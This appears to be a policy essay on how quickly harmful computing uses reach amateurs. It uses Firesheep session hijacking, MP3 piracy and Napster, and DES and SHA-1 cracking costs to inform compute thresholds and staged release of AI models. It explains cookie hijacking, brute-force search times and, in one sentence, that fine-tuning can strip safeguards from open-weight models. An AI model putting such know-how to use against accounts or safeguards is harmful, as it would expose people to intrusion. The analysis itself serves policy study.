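# How quickly harmful uses spread once amateurs can afford the compute

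## The question and the dates a lag runs between

At first, only a government, a university or a large company can carry out many harmful uses of computing. Processing then gets cheaper, and some years later a private person can do the same thing on equipment from a shop. Widespread harm may follow quickly, after a long wait, or never. The length of these delays matters to governments and AI developers because two common proposals for limiting the misuse of AI depend on it: regulating models by the amount of computation used to train them, and giving a capable model to a few users before everyone else gets it. Neither measure is likely to keep an ability out of reach permanently, but each may delay access to it, and the question is for how long.

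### Basic terms

Compute is the processing a task needs. AI developers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A model needs compute for training and again each time someone runs it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, the main phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Putting a question to a finished model costs very little by comparison. Cheaper kinds of training start from a model someone else has paid for. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of examples. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of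 a stronger one, and researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model is reachable only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut users off. Some services fall in between, letting customers fine-tune a model without holding the weights. Once weights are released, they cannot be recalled, and a user who has them can strip out the safeguards by fine-tuning. Open-weight models also follow closed ones fairly closely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in hacking-related ability at six to seven months in October 2026.

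A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to an AI model if its training used more than a stated number of FLOP. Such a rule is practical because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, whereas tests reveal dangerous abilities only afterwards, if at all.

Staged release means giving a model first to selected users and only later, if ever, to everyone. It can reveal faults while few people have access. It is also meant to guard against misuse by letting defenders prepare before attackers have the same model.

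### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Two cost trends run in opposite directions here, and confusing them leads to bad estimates. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the standard account. They treat a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions. Money *i* buys a number of operations, at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and those operations yield performance, at a rate that depends on the quality of the algorithms:

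*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ stands for the hardware and *f*ₐ for the algorithms. Both improve with time, so the same money yields more performance each year.

Their example is an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two trends they report roughly account for the fall. Operations per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period, and the operations needed for that accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together they give a 160-fold reduction, compared with an observed reduction of a little over 200-fold. Most of the saving came from better algorithms, which a government cannot hold back by restricting the sale of chips.

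Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of this improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, which benefits the largest spenders too. Suppose some dangerous ability appears once performance passes a certain level. A large investor reaches that level first, a mid-sized company follows after further efficiency gains, and eventually an individual does too. By then, the large investor has reached a higher level of performance.

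This simple version assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, but the leaders have raised theirs steeply. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given date) is rising 3.5-fold a year, even though a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Training costs are rising because developers choose to buy far more compute than efficiency gains save them.

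The price of running models shows the same split. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the frontier models of the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and use more computation to reason before they answer.

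In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy analyst Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Someone who wants to know how fast the most advanced AI is progressing, or to limit how many countries can build it, has a frontier target and can focus on a few enormous computing clusters. Someone who wants to stop a novice from getting help with an attack on the power grid has a fixed-capability target. The capability needed to provide that help stays the same as the frontier advances, and more people can reach it each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of soil. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. This is a rule of thumb,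 not a measurement, and it may hold for some tasks but not others.

Pilz and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to shrink wherever performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has barely improved them since. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact condition by comparing two developers whose effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, with one factor larger than the other. If the measure of performance has an upper bound, such as a test score out of 100, the gap between the two shrinks to nothing in the long run. If it has no bound, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. The length of the longest job a model can finish has no upper bound, and the bigger spender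 stays ahead on that measure.

As long as efficiency keeps improving, small spenders eventually reach a fixed level of capability, however far they trail large spenders. The size of that gap therefore matters less for misuse than it may seem to. It does affect whether a defender with the newest model can still outdo an attacker with an old one.

### Five dates and two lags

The history of a harmful use can be set out as five dates.

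1. First demonstration: a well-funded group shows that the thing can be done.
2. Affordable to an amateur: the cheapest way of doing it comes within the means of a person or small group with no institutional backing, no specialist training in the method and a few thousand dollars.
3. Packaged tool: someone publishes or sells software that lets others use the method without understanding it.
4. First documented harmful use by amateurs.
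5. Wide use: the harm is frequent enough to appear in statistics and not only as single cases.

The affordability lag runs from the first demonstration to the day an amateur can afford the compute. The uptake lag runs from that day until harmful use is widespread. The packaged tool and the first documented harm normally fall within the uptake lag and help explain its length. The order can vary, since a clever hobbyist may do harm before any packaged tool exists.

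For AI, the second date, when an ability becomes affordable, is the earliest date on which any way of acquiring it comes within an amateur's reach. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves, then drop that assumption. If a developer publishes a model's weights, an amateur needs only enough hardware to run it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Training a comparable model independently would still have been far beyond a private budget. An amateur might also use stolen weights, or a closed service whose safeguards can be circumvented.

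Controls on compute and on release can lengthen the affordability lag. Staged release does so directly, by keeping the weights away from the public. A compute threshold does so indirectly, by placing duties on whoever trains a large model, which may lead the developer to keep the model closed or delay it. Under either measure, someone else can still train an equivalent model later for less money. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, therefore expect dangerous abilities to spread even if the leading companies restrict access. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A threshold has to fall at the same pace to keep covering models of the same ability, and it would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip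 were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

Once an amateur can afford the capability, these controls can do very little. The uptake lag depends on whether anyone writes a good tool, how many people want to do the harm, what the police do about it and how soon the targets protect themselves. Takedowns are a partial exception. Websites that host models and software can remove harmful ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual users, although determined ones find copies elsewhere. Takedowns lengthen the uptake lag somewhat, and they control distribution after the weights are already public.

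### Choices that move the dates

The size of the budget is the most arbitrary choice. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor *r* each year, giving the amateur ten times as much money brings the affordable date forward by log 10 / log *r* years. That is about two years if the cost falls threefold annually, and under seven months if it falls sixtyfold, so the assumed budget matters less the faster the cost falls. Analysts should choose the budget before looking at the history, since it is easy to settle on a figure that gives the lag they expected.

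Skill is harder to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which the company may consider, besides monetary cost, whether an attacker can get computers, restricted materials or laboratory facilities. According to a footnote to that policy, money may become less of a barrier as training and adaptation get cheaper. This seems right, so an affordability lag is more informative about some harms than others. To crack passwords, a person needs almost nothing beyond a computer and the software. For a biological weapon, cheap access to an AI model removes only one of several obstacles. The fourth date also depends on who counts as an amateur. If self-taught experts do, the first harm will often come before the packaged tool.

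A well-documented case identifies an incident, a date and a method, and gives some reason to think that the culprit was an amateur. Court files and police reports often do this, but press accounts do it less reliably. Evidence for one date is easily mistaken for evidence of another. The press release for the Safety Report, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), mentions underground marketplaces that sell pre-packaged AI tools for attacks. That helps to fix the third date but not the fourth. The Safety Report itself describes AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery as well documented, but says systematic data on how common they are remains limited. For those harms, the fourth date has therefore passed, but nobody can fix the fifth with much confidence.

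### Three ways to get a date wrong

The first error is to judge what was feasible in the past by what people learned later. The ImageNet classifier that cost $5 to train in 2021 would have cost over $1,000 in 2017. Pricing the 2021 classifier's operations on 2017 hardware, which was about four times worse value, gives only $20, because it assumes methods that nobody had yet. This error puts the affordable date too early, which makes the affordability lag look too short and the uptake lag too long.

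Counting a demonstration as a harm makes the uptake lag look shorter than it is. A researcher who breaks into a test account on a conference stage shows that the attack works, and perhaps that a tool exists, but not that any amateur has hurt anyone. Download counts can mislead in the same way, because they include people who are curious or checking their own security as well as those who intend harm.

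A more consequential mistake, for anyone judging compute controls, is to confuse a lack of tools with a lack of compute. If hardly any amateurs are doing something harmful, the reason may be that the available software is unpleasant to use, not that they can't afford the compute. An analyst who overlooks this will conclude that the compute became affordable later than it did, blame hardware prices for a delay they did not cause, and expect too much from restrictions on hardware. Firesheep is a clear example.

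### A short example: Firesheep

Firesheep was an add-on for the Firefox web browser that let its user take over strangers' accounts on a shared wireless network. It worked because many websites in 2010 encrypted the login page but not the pages after it. Once a user had logged in, the site sent the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that marks the user as logged in, and the browser returned it unencrypted with every later request. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2010) explained that an eavesdropper who copied the cookie did not need the password, because the website would accept the cookie as proof of identity.

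The security journalist Brian Krebs (2010) quoted a research director at the security company McAfee who said that people had been discussing such attacks since at least 2003. In *Firesheep, a day later*, Eric Butler, who wrote Firesheep, traces notable papers and tools back to at least 2004 and lists three earlier programs that did the same job: the pair Ferret and Hamster in 2007, Cookie Monster in 2008 and FBController in 2009. These ran on ordinary computers, so no well-funded group had to go first. For this attack, the first demonstration and the affordable date more or less coincide, in 2004 at the latest, and the affordability lag is close to zero. Yet most people who used the tools were still what Butler calls tech-savvy people, hackers and geeks.

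The packaged tool came on 24 October 2010, when Butler (2010) announced Firesheep at the ToorCon security conference in San Diego. The user opened a sidebar, clicked a button to start capturing, and waited for names and photographs of other people on the network to appear. Double-clicking one of them logged the user in as that person. Butler said it did exactly what the older programs did, with a simpler interface. The programmer Simon Willison wrote the next day, "Always possible of course, but it's never been made easy before" (Willison (2010)). The packaged tool could also be dated to Hamster in 2007, which Butler concedes was easy to use "for geeks", but 2010 fits better with the definition above, which requires that the user need not understand the method. Even then the packaging was imperfect. Krebs found that on his own networks Firesheep captured only his own logins, apparently because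 some wireless adapters do not pass on other people's traffic.

Butler reported more than 129,000 downloads within just over a day of its release, and the slides for *Firesheep* (Butler and Gallagher, 2010) give a total of 919,997 by 9 December. Hardware prices cannot explain the timing, because the hardware had been cheap for about six years with almost no public uptake before the method reached hundreds of thousands of people in under seven weeks.

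The first documented harm is much harder to date. Within a week another developer had released Idiocy, a program that automatically hijacked Twitter accounts and posted from them to warn the victims, as Butler describes in *Firesheep, a week later*. On 10 November an editorial in The Harvard Crimson, *A Woolly Decision* (2010), stated that Firesheep had enabled inexperienced hackers to hijack Facebook and Twitter accounts. This is plausible, but an opinion piece is weak evidence for a date. The best-known incident came in March 2011, when someone took over the actor Ashton Kutcher's Twitter account, which had 6.4 million followers, during the TED conference and posted two messages. The victim and the day are known, but The Register's *Firesheep hack catches out Mr Demi Moore* (2011) identified Firesheep only as the probable means. The messages, reproduced in the Los Angeles Times' *Ashton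 Kutcher’s Twitter account gets hacked, Punk’d, at TED Conference* (2011), protested the site's lack of encryption. Whoever wrote them understood the flaw, so may not have been an amateur in the relevant sense, and did little damage. Depending on how strictly one defines the first documented harm, the fourth date falls within weeks of the release, or in March 2011, or remains open.

The download figures can't date wide use, for the reason already given, so the fifth date has to stay blank. Any estimate would also have to allow for the defences that were arriving at the same time. Encrypted connections of the kind that stop this attack had existed since 1994. Butler and Gallagher, in *Firesheep, three weeks later*, report that by then GitHub, Dropbox and two other services had protected their users, Hotmail had added encryption as an option that users had to find and switch on, and Facebook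 was still exposed. In March 2011, the month of the Kutcher incident, Twitter offered a setting to encrypt everything, and the security company Sophos advised users to turn it on (Global Security Mag, *Sophos urges users to "turn on new Twitter security option today*, 2011).

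## File sharing: from the MP3 encoder to Napster

The harmful use here is sharing commercial recordings over a network without permission. US courts held that this was illegal, but economists still disagree about how much damage it did. Unlike in the Firesheep case, there was a clear delay before amateurs could afford the compute, because compressing a recording enough to send over a telephone line at first required laboratory equipment.

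### From the laboratory to the home computer

A compact disc stores stereo sound at 1.41 Mbit/s, so a four-minute song takes up about 42 MB. Sending that through a 28.8 kbit/s modem, typical of home connections in the mid-1990s, would have taken more than three hours. MP3 compression leaves out detail the ear barely notices. At 128 kbit/s, a common setting, the same song takes up 3.84 MB.

Much of the development took place at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute. The institute's *The mp3 History* says that compressing music took hours even on high-performance computers until May 1987, when the team built a machine from several signal processors that could do it in real time. *30 years of MP3* (Haas, 2020) recounts that in spring 1990 the institute sent music of near-CD quality over a digital telephone line in real time. That is the best candidate for the first demonstration because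 the music was sent as well as compressed. The method was a predecessor of MP3, whose specification was not final until 1992.

Until 1994, making MP3 files required very expensive hardware, according to RareWares's *FhG l3enc MP3 Encoder*, a page on an archive of old audio software. On 13 July 1994 Fraunhofer released an encoder that ran on an ordinary PC. (Fraunhofer's own history gives the year as 1995, but the file that came with the program is dated July 1994.) That file, Fraunhofer IIS's *ISO-MPEG Audio Layer 3 software only Encoder and Decoder for PCs* (1994), lists speeds for a 486DX2/66, a processor found in many home computers. Each minute of stereo took about 14 minutes to encode and three to decode, so a four-minute song took about 56 minutes to encode and another 12 to decode before anyone could listen to it. This was slow, but amateurs could afford it from July 1994.

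Sending the finished file took about 18 minutes at 28.8 kbit/s, so in 1994 processing was a tighter limit than the telephone line. But only one person has to encode a song, however many people copy it, and in 1995 Fraunhofer released a Windows player that decoded MP3 files as they played. After that, the modem was the main limit for most people who wanted a copy. Twelve such songs took over three and a half hours to download at home but only about six minutes on a 1 Mbit/s line, and universities had fast connections years before most homes did.

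### Copying before Napster

By late 1995 Usenet, a network of discussion boards, was full of pirated music files, although the journalist Stephen Witt, in *The Dawn of Online Music Piracy*, describes most of them as demonstrations rather than whole songs. The first organised release group to adopt the MP3 format, Compress 'Da Audio, put out a Metallica single in August 1996 on four floppy disks, which it sent by post. Later that month a rival group published instructions for copying CDs, with a link to Fraunhofer's encoder and the serial numbers to unlock it. Fraunhofer says instead that an Australian student bought the encoder with a stolen credit card number and gave it away, also in 1996. By early 1997, according to Witt, the groups were releasing whole albums through university servers and chat networks.

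Court papers support the 1996 date. A member of another group, Rabid Neurosis, pleaded guilty in 2009. According to The Register (2009), the plea agreement put the group's first release in 1996 and its total at more than 25,000 titles. Prosecutors were more cautious in the Department of Justice's *Four Members of Alleged Internet Music Piracy Group Charged with Copyright Infringement*, which dates the group's activity from "at least 1999". The first documented harm by amateurs can still be placed in 1996 with reasonable confidence. These were small groups without institutional backing, although two of Rabid Neurosis's best sources worked at a CD factory, an advantage that would have been hard to buy.

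### What Napster's index added

For most people the remaining difficulty was finding the music, because they had to know which chat channel or server to try. Shawn Fanning, who was 18, had met Sean Parker in a chat channel where both complained about how inefficient file swapping was. Fanning wrote Napster, and they launched it in June 1999.

The federal appeals court ruling in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (Ninth Circuit, 2001) describes how Napster worked. A user put MP3 files in a folder. When the user logged on, the program sent the file names to Napster's servers, which added them to a directory of everything available at that moment. Each new user could therefore add to the supply. Anyone could search the directory by artist or title. When a user chose a file, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that held it, and the song went directly from that computer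 to the user's. Napster ran about 150 servers, according to the district court's *DMCA Ruling*, but it stored no music and did not have to pay for the bandwidth to send any.

Napster, the packaged tool in this case, arrived three years after the first documented harm. According to the audience-measurement company Media Metrix, it grew from 1.1 million US home users in February 2000 to 6.7 million in August, or 8.5% of Americans online at home (Deseret News, 2000). Home connections did not get six times faster in those six months. They were still poor in 2002, when many downloads never finished, yet millions of people put up with them. Faster lines probably helped, especially on campuses, but Napster's searchable index explains the timing better.

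Some published totals are much larger. The Register (2000) reported that Napster claimed around 32 million users by October 2000, but that figure counted everyone who had ever used it. The monthly audience peaked in February 2001 at 26.4 million home users across 14 countries, according to ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps*. August 2000 is a reasonable date for wide use, since by then about one in twelve Americans online at home was using the program.

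### What restriction achieved

The central index also made Napster easy to shut down, because a court could give orders to the company that ran it. A district judge ordered Napster to stop in July 2000. The appeals court suspended the order and then, in February 2001, upheld most of it, accepting that as much as 87% of the files on the service might be under copyright. Under a revised order, the record companies had to name the works they owned and Napster had to block them. Its first filter checked file names, which users evaded by changing the spelling. Its second compared the sound and worked better, but the district judge wanted infringement of the listed works brought "down to zero" and ordered Napster to keep file transfers switched off. The service never resumed after July 2001. Judge Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, upheld the shutdown order. Napster settled for about $26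 million and declared bankruptcy, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*.

Sharing did fall for a while. Between February and June 2001, as the filters took effect, the number of Napster users dropped by 31% and the time they spent on it by 65%. Many switched to other file-swapping programs. MediaPost's *No Napster?* (2001) reports that the number of US home users of these programs rose from 1.2 million in March to 6.9 million in August. Napster still had 10.8 million in March. If nobody used both, the number of active sharers fell from 12 million to about 7 million, or roughly 40%. The legal news service Out-Law reported a similar decline in Europe, where the share of internet users reached by file-swapping services fell from 16% in February to 7.6% in August. Part of the decline was probably seasonal, since students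 lose their campus connections in summer.

By December 2002, the network behind KaZaA, one of Napster's successors, had 3.5 million people connected at once, and the next largest had about 1.5 million. These figures count simultaneous users, so they can't be compared directly with Napster's monthly totals, but they suggest that the court order gave only a short respite, somewhere between a few months and a year and a half.

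Napster's successors were also harder to shut down. Volunteers had worked out how Napster's servers communicated and written a free version, OpenNap, which anyone could run. Gnutella, released in 2000, had no central server, and each user's computer passed searches on to others. KaZaA spread its index across some of its users' machines. BitTorrent, released in 2001, split files into pieces that downloaders supplied to one another. Courts could still act against the companies behind such programs, but there was often no single index to switch off.

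Most music CDs had no copy protection, but film studios encrypted their DVDs. In late 1999 a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption, appeared online. A New York court ordered a magazine to take it off its website in 2000, but other sites already had copies. This kind of encryption has to stop everyone, because one person who breaks it can share unprotected files with all the rest.

From 2003 the US recording industry sued thousands of individuals. File sharing dropped that summer, though perhaps partly because students were away, and the number of US users doubled between January 2004 and January 2006. The lawsuits may have slowed growth, but they did not reverse it.

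Cheap legal music came late. Apple's iTunes store opened in the United States in 2003 but had little effect on the industry's sales until 2005, and subscriptions and streaming first passed 5% of US consumer revenue in 2011. The volume of material moving through file sharing grew by over 40% between 2008 and 2014, although many people credit these services with reducing piracy. That figure includes films, which are far larger than songs, so it does not show whether people were copying less music.

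### The dispute over lost sales

US album sales fell by 22.5% between 1999 and 2002. Comparing the sales of heavily and rarely downloaded albums cannot show whether file sharing caused the fall, because popular albums are both bought and downloaded more. Comparing how much music people buy with how much they download has a similar flaw, because those who download a lot may have little money to spend on music anyway.

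In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, the economists Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) used German school holidays to estimate how downloads affected US album sales, because the holidays should change US downloads without directly changing sales. German students supplied many of the files that Americans downloaded, and when they were at home more files were available and transfers were quicker. The economists matched 1.75 million downloads, logged by two OpenNap servers over 17 weeks in late 2002, to weekly US sales of 680 albums. The estimated effect on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, or 3% of sales and less than a third of the decline in 2002.

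Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, has attacked this result for years. *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test* (Liebowitz, 2010) calculated that, on Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's figures, American file sharing would fall to zero if every German secondary student were at school. *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (Liebowitz, 2016) also complains that they never published the download data. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, reply that downloads are very unevenly spread. Most albums had none in a given week, so a few heavily downloaded ones can produce an estimated effect larger than the overall average. This shows that the arithmetic is possible, but not that German users, 13.5% of those in the data, had so much influence. Nobody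 else can check that without the data.

Liebowitz (2008) compared record sales in 99 US cities from 1998 to 2003 and attributed the whole decline to file sharing, but the study measured internet access, not file sharing itself. *How much of the decline in sound recording sales is due to file-sharing?* (Liebowitz, 2014) converted the results of 12 studies to one measure, the share of the decline that file sharing explains. Seven and a half of the 12 attributed all of the decline to file sharing (one study had two results, so each counts as half), and the rest attributed about half of it on average. The conversion is useful because the two sides often cite percentages of different things. A loss of 20% of all sales would explain nearly the whole fall by 2002, whereas 20% of the fall would be a small effect. But Liebowitz included only studies that had found harm, so their average overstates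 what the literature as a whole supports.

There is also some evidence that sales would have fallen anyway. US households without a computer cut their spending on CDs by 43% between 1999 and 2004. This is weak evidence, because they may have been getting copied discs from friends, and the households still without a computer in 2004 were probably poorer than those without one in 1999. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also point out that revenue had risen by about 75% in the 1990s, when people were replacing old records with CDs, and had dropped by 30 to 40% once before, around 1980. File sharing probably reduced sales, and quite possibly caused a large part of the decline up to 2005, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused all of the decline or none of it.

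### The two lags

The affordability lag was about four years, from spring 1990 to July 1994. The end date is secure, but the start date is less certain. Counting from the 1987 machine would make the lag seven years, and counting from the final specification in 1992 would make it less than two.

The uptake lag, the better measured of the two lags, was about six years, from July 1994 to August 2000. It is about five years if counted from 1995, when home computers could play the files directly, and six and a half if counted from July 1994 to Napster's peak in February 2001. Napster launched nearly five years after the July 1994 start date, and wide use followed within 14 months.

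In these figures, the copying itself counts as the harm. Someone who counts only lost sales would have to move the last date to 2001 or 2002, when the fall in sales became large, and decide how much of that fall file sharing caused.

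## Password and cipher cracking

The harmful uses of code-breaking are reading other people's encrypted messages, forging their signatures and getting into their accounts. Whoever designs a cipher decides how much compute an attacker will need, so people tried to calculate the affordability lag in advance, whereas historians can only measure it afterwards for file sharing. These forecasts go back to the 1970s, so we can check them.

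### Hashes, keys and search time

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. If the cipher has no flaw, an attacker who knows part of the original text must try keys one by one until one produces that part. This is called exhaustive search, or brute force.

A hash function turns any input, such as a password, into a short string of fixed length. Computing the hash is quick, but working backwards from it is impractical. A well-run website stores only the hash of each password. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database has to guess a password, hash it, compare, and repeat. This happens on the thief's own machine, so the site can't slow it down or lock the account.

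The expected search time is the same in both cases:

*T* = *N* / (2*R*)

*N* is the number of possible keys or passwords, and *R* is the number of guesses per second. The 2 is there because, on average, the right guess comes halfway through the possibilities.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher from 1977, has a 56-bit key, so *N* is 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA*, by Kumar, Paar and colleagues, gives the speed of a Pentium 4, a common PC processor of the early 2000s, as about 2 million keys a second, which makes *T* about 570 years. COPACOBANA, the machine they built in 2006, tested 48 billion keys a second, which cuts *T* to 8.7 days.

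For a password of eight characters picked at random from the 95 on a keyboard, *N* is 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reports how fast various chips compute SHA-1, a hash function that many websites once used for passwords. One core of a server processor computed about 10 million hashes a second, so the search would take ten years on average. A GTX 970, a gaming graphics card from 2014, computed 3.7 billion a second, which cuts the search to ten days. An RTX 4090, a 2022 card that cost nearly five times as much, computes about 50 billion a second and would need 18 hours. Adding one random character to the password multiplies all these times by 95.

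### The falling price of a DES key

In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in roughly a day, according to O'Reilly's *Breaking DES*. There is no public evidence that anyone built it, though an intelligence agency could have afforded to. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours.

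Volunteers pooling idle computers over the internet broke a DES key in a public contest in 1997, and another in 39 days in early 1998. This method was little use for spying because, as Diffie pointed out, nobody can hide a collaboration that large. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, won the next contest with a single machine that had cost less than $250,000. EFF reported that it tested over 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. That was lucky, because the machine had tried only about a quarter of the keys, and at that speed a search takes 4.7 days on average. EFF wanted to refute US officials who said that breaking one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks. It published the complete design as a printed book, and its director predicted that within five years a teenager might build a DES cracker for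 a school science fair.

Eight years after EFF built its DES cracker, building a cheaper one still took a team from two German universities. Their machine, COPACOBANA, used 120 FPGAs, mass-produced chips that the buyer can configure for a particular job, and cost under $10,000 in materials and manufacturing. Comparing that directly with EFF's $250,000 exaggerates how much cheaper the hardware had become. EFF had ordered custom chips, and Rambus' *DES Key Search* says most of the EFF project's budget went on one-time research and design.

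Ten thousand dollars is somewhat more than an amateur's budget. If prices halved every 18 months, a similar machine would have cost about $2,500 in 2009. By 2012, according to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*, a cloud service let the public recover a DES key in about 24 hours without building anything. Counting from EFF's machine, the affordability lag was therefore 11 to 14 years. If an intelligence agency secretly built Diffie and Hellman's machine around 1980, the lag would be closer to 30 years.

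By then DES had an official replacement. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted a stronger cipher in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005. But Diffie (1998), in the foreword to EFF's book, had correctly predicted that people would go on using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment that relied on it. In January 2026 Google's incident-response division, Mandiant, was still finding clients that used Net-NTLMv1, an old Windows login protocol that relies on DES. To persuade them to stop, it published tables that let anyone recover the keys in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. *Into The Rainbow* (Knecht, 2026) explains that an attacker can use the keys to reconstruct the hash of the user's password. The tables store the results of a very long computation in compressed form. Google ran that computation once, and everyone else can reuse the results, much as users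 of an open-weight model reuse its training.

### Forecasting how long a key will last

In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and five colleagues set out a general method for calculating how long different attackers would need to find a key. They sorted attackers by budget and worked out the best hardware each could buy in late 1995. The last three rows of the table are based on custom chips.

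| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Casual hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
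| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The 40-bit column mattered because US export rules generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Two students in Paris had recently used idle computers at their school to break a 40-bit Netscape browser key in a few days.

Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, one extra bit offsets 18 months of progress. Protecting data for 20 years therefore takes 13.3 extra bits, which Blaze and colleagues round up to 14. Adding these to the 75 bits needed against an intelligence agency gives 89, and they recommend at least 90.

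The same reasoning gives the life of an existing barrier. If a given budget finds a key in time *T*₀ today, and computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years, the time until that budget can do it in *T*₁ is:

*t* = *d* × log₂(*T*₀ / *T*₁)

The $10,000 attacker's time would fall from 556 days to one week in 9.5 years, around the middle of 2005. Blaze and colleagues predicted less than a week "in ten years time", which turned out to be quite accurate. COPACOBANA needed 8.7 days in 2006, and SciEngines' *COPACOBANA* gives an average of no more than a week for what seems to be a later version.

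The 1996 method worked well for off-the-shelf hardware, which is what an amateur would buy, but its figures for custom chips were much less accurate. EFF's machine, built more than two years later, was about 30 times slower than those figures imply for the same money. The figures are based on a price of $10 per chip however few the buyer orders, but someone who builds a single machine has to pay the whole cost of the design.

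*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* assumes that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982 and extrapolates from there, rather than guessing at attackers' budgets. Adding one bit every 18 months gives about 65 bits for 1996, ten fewer than Blaze and colleagues' figure for an intelligence agency. Ten bits amount to 15 years of progress at that rate, so the choice of attacker can matter far more than a small error in the doubling time.

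Both methods assume that nobody finds anything faster than brute force.

### SHA-1: the forecast and the outcome

A digital signature covers the hash of a document. If someone finds two documents with the same hash, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding a collision doesn't help recover a password from its hash. Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force would take about 2⁸⁰ computations. In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang described a method that needed only 2⁶⁹, and by 2012 Marc Stevens had reduced this to about 2⁶⁰.

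Jesse Walker of Intel then estimated the cost of the attack, and Schneier reprinted his calculation in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* in October 2012. Walker assumed that each hash takes 2¹⁴ processor cycles, making 2⁷⁴ for the whole attack. A server runs about 2⁶¹ cycles a year, so the attack needs 2¹³, or 8,192, server-years. At Amazon's rental price of about $350 per server per year, the attack would cost $2.77 million. If computing power doubled every 18 months and rents stayed the same, the cost would fall to $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. Walker expected organised crime to be able to afford it by 2018 and a university research project by 2021.

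The table compares this forecast with later figures. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 apply Walker's rate of decline to those years.

| Year | Forecast | Later figure for the same kind of collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (estimate) |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000 for the second of two phases |
| 2020 | about $70,000 | $11,000 (estimate) |

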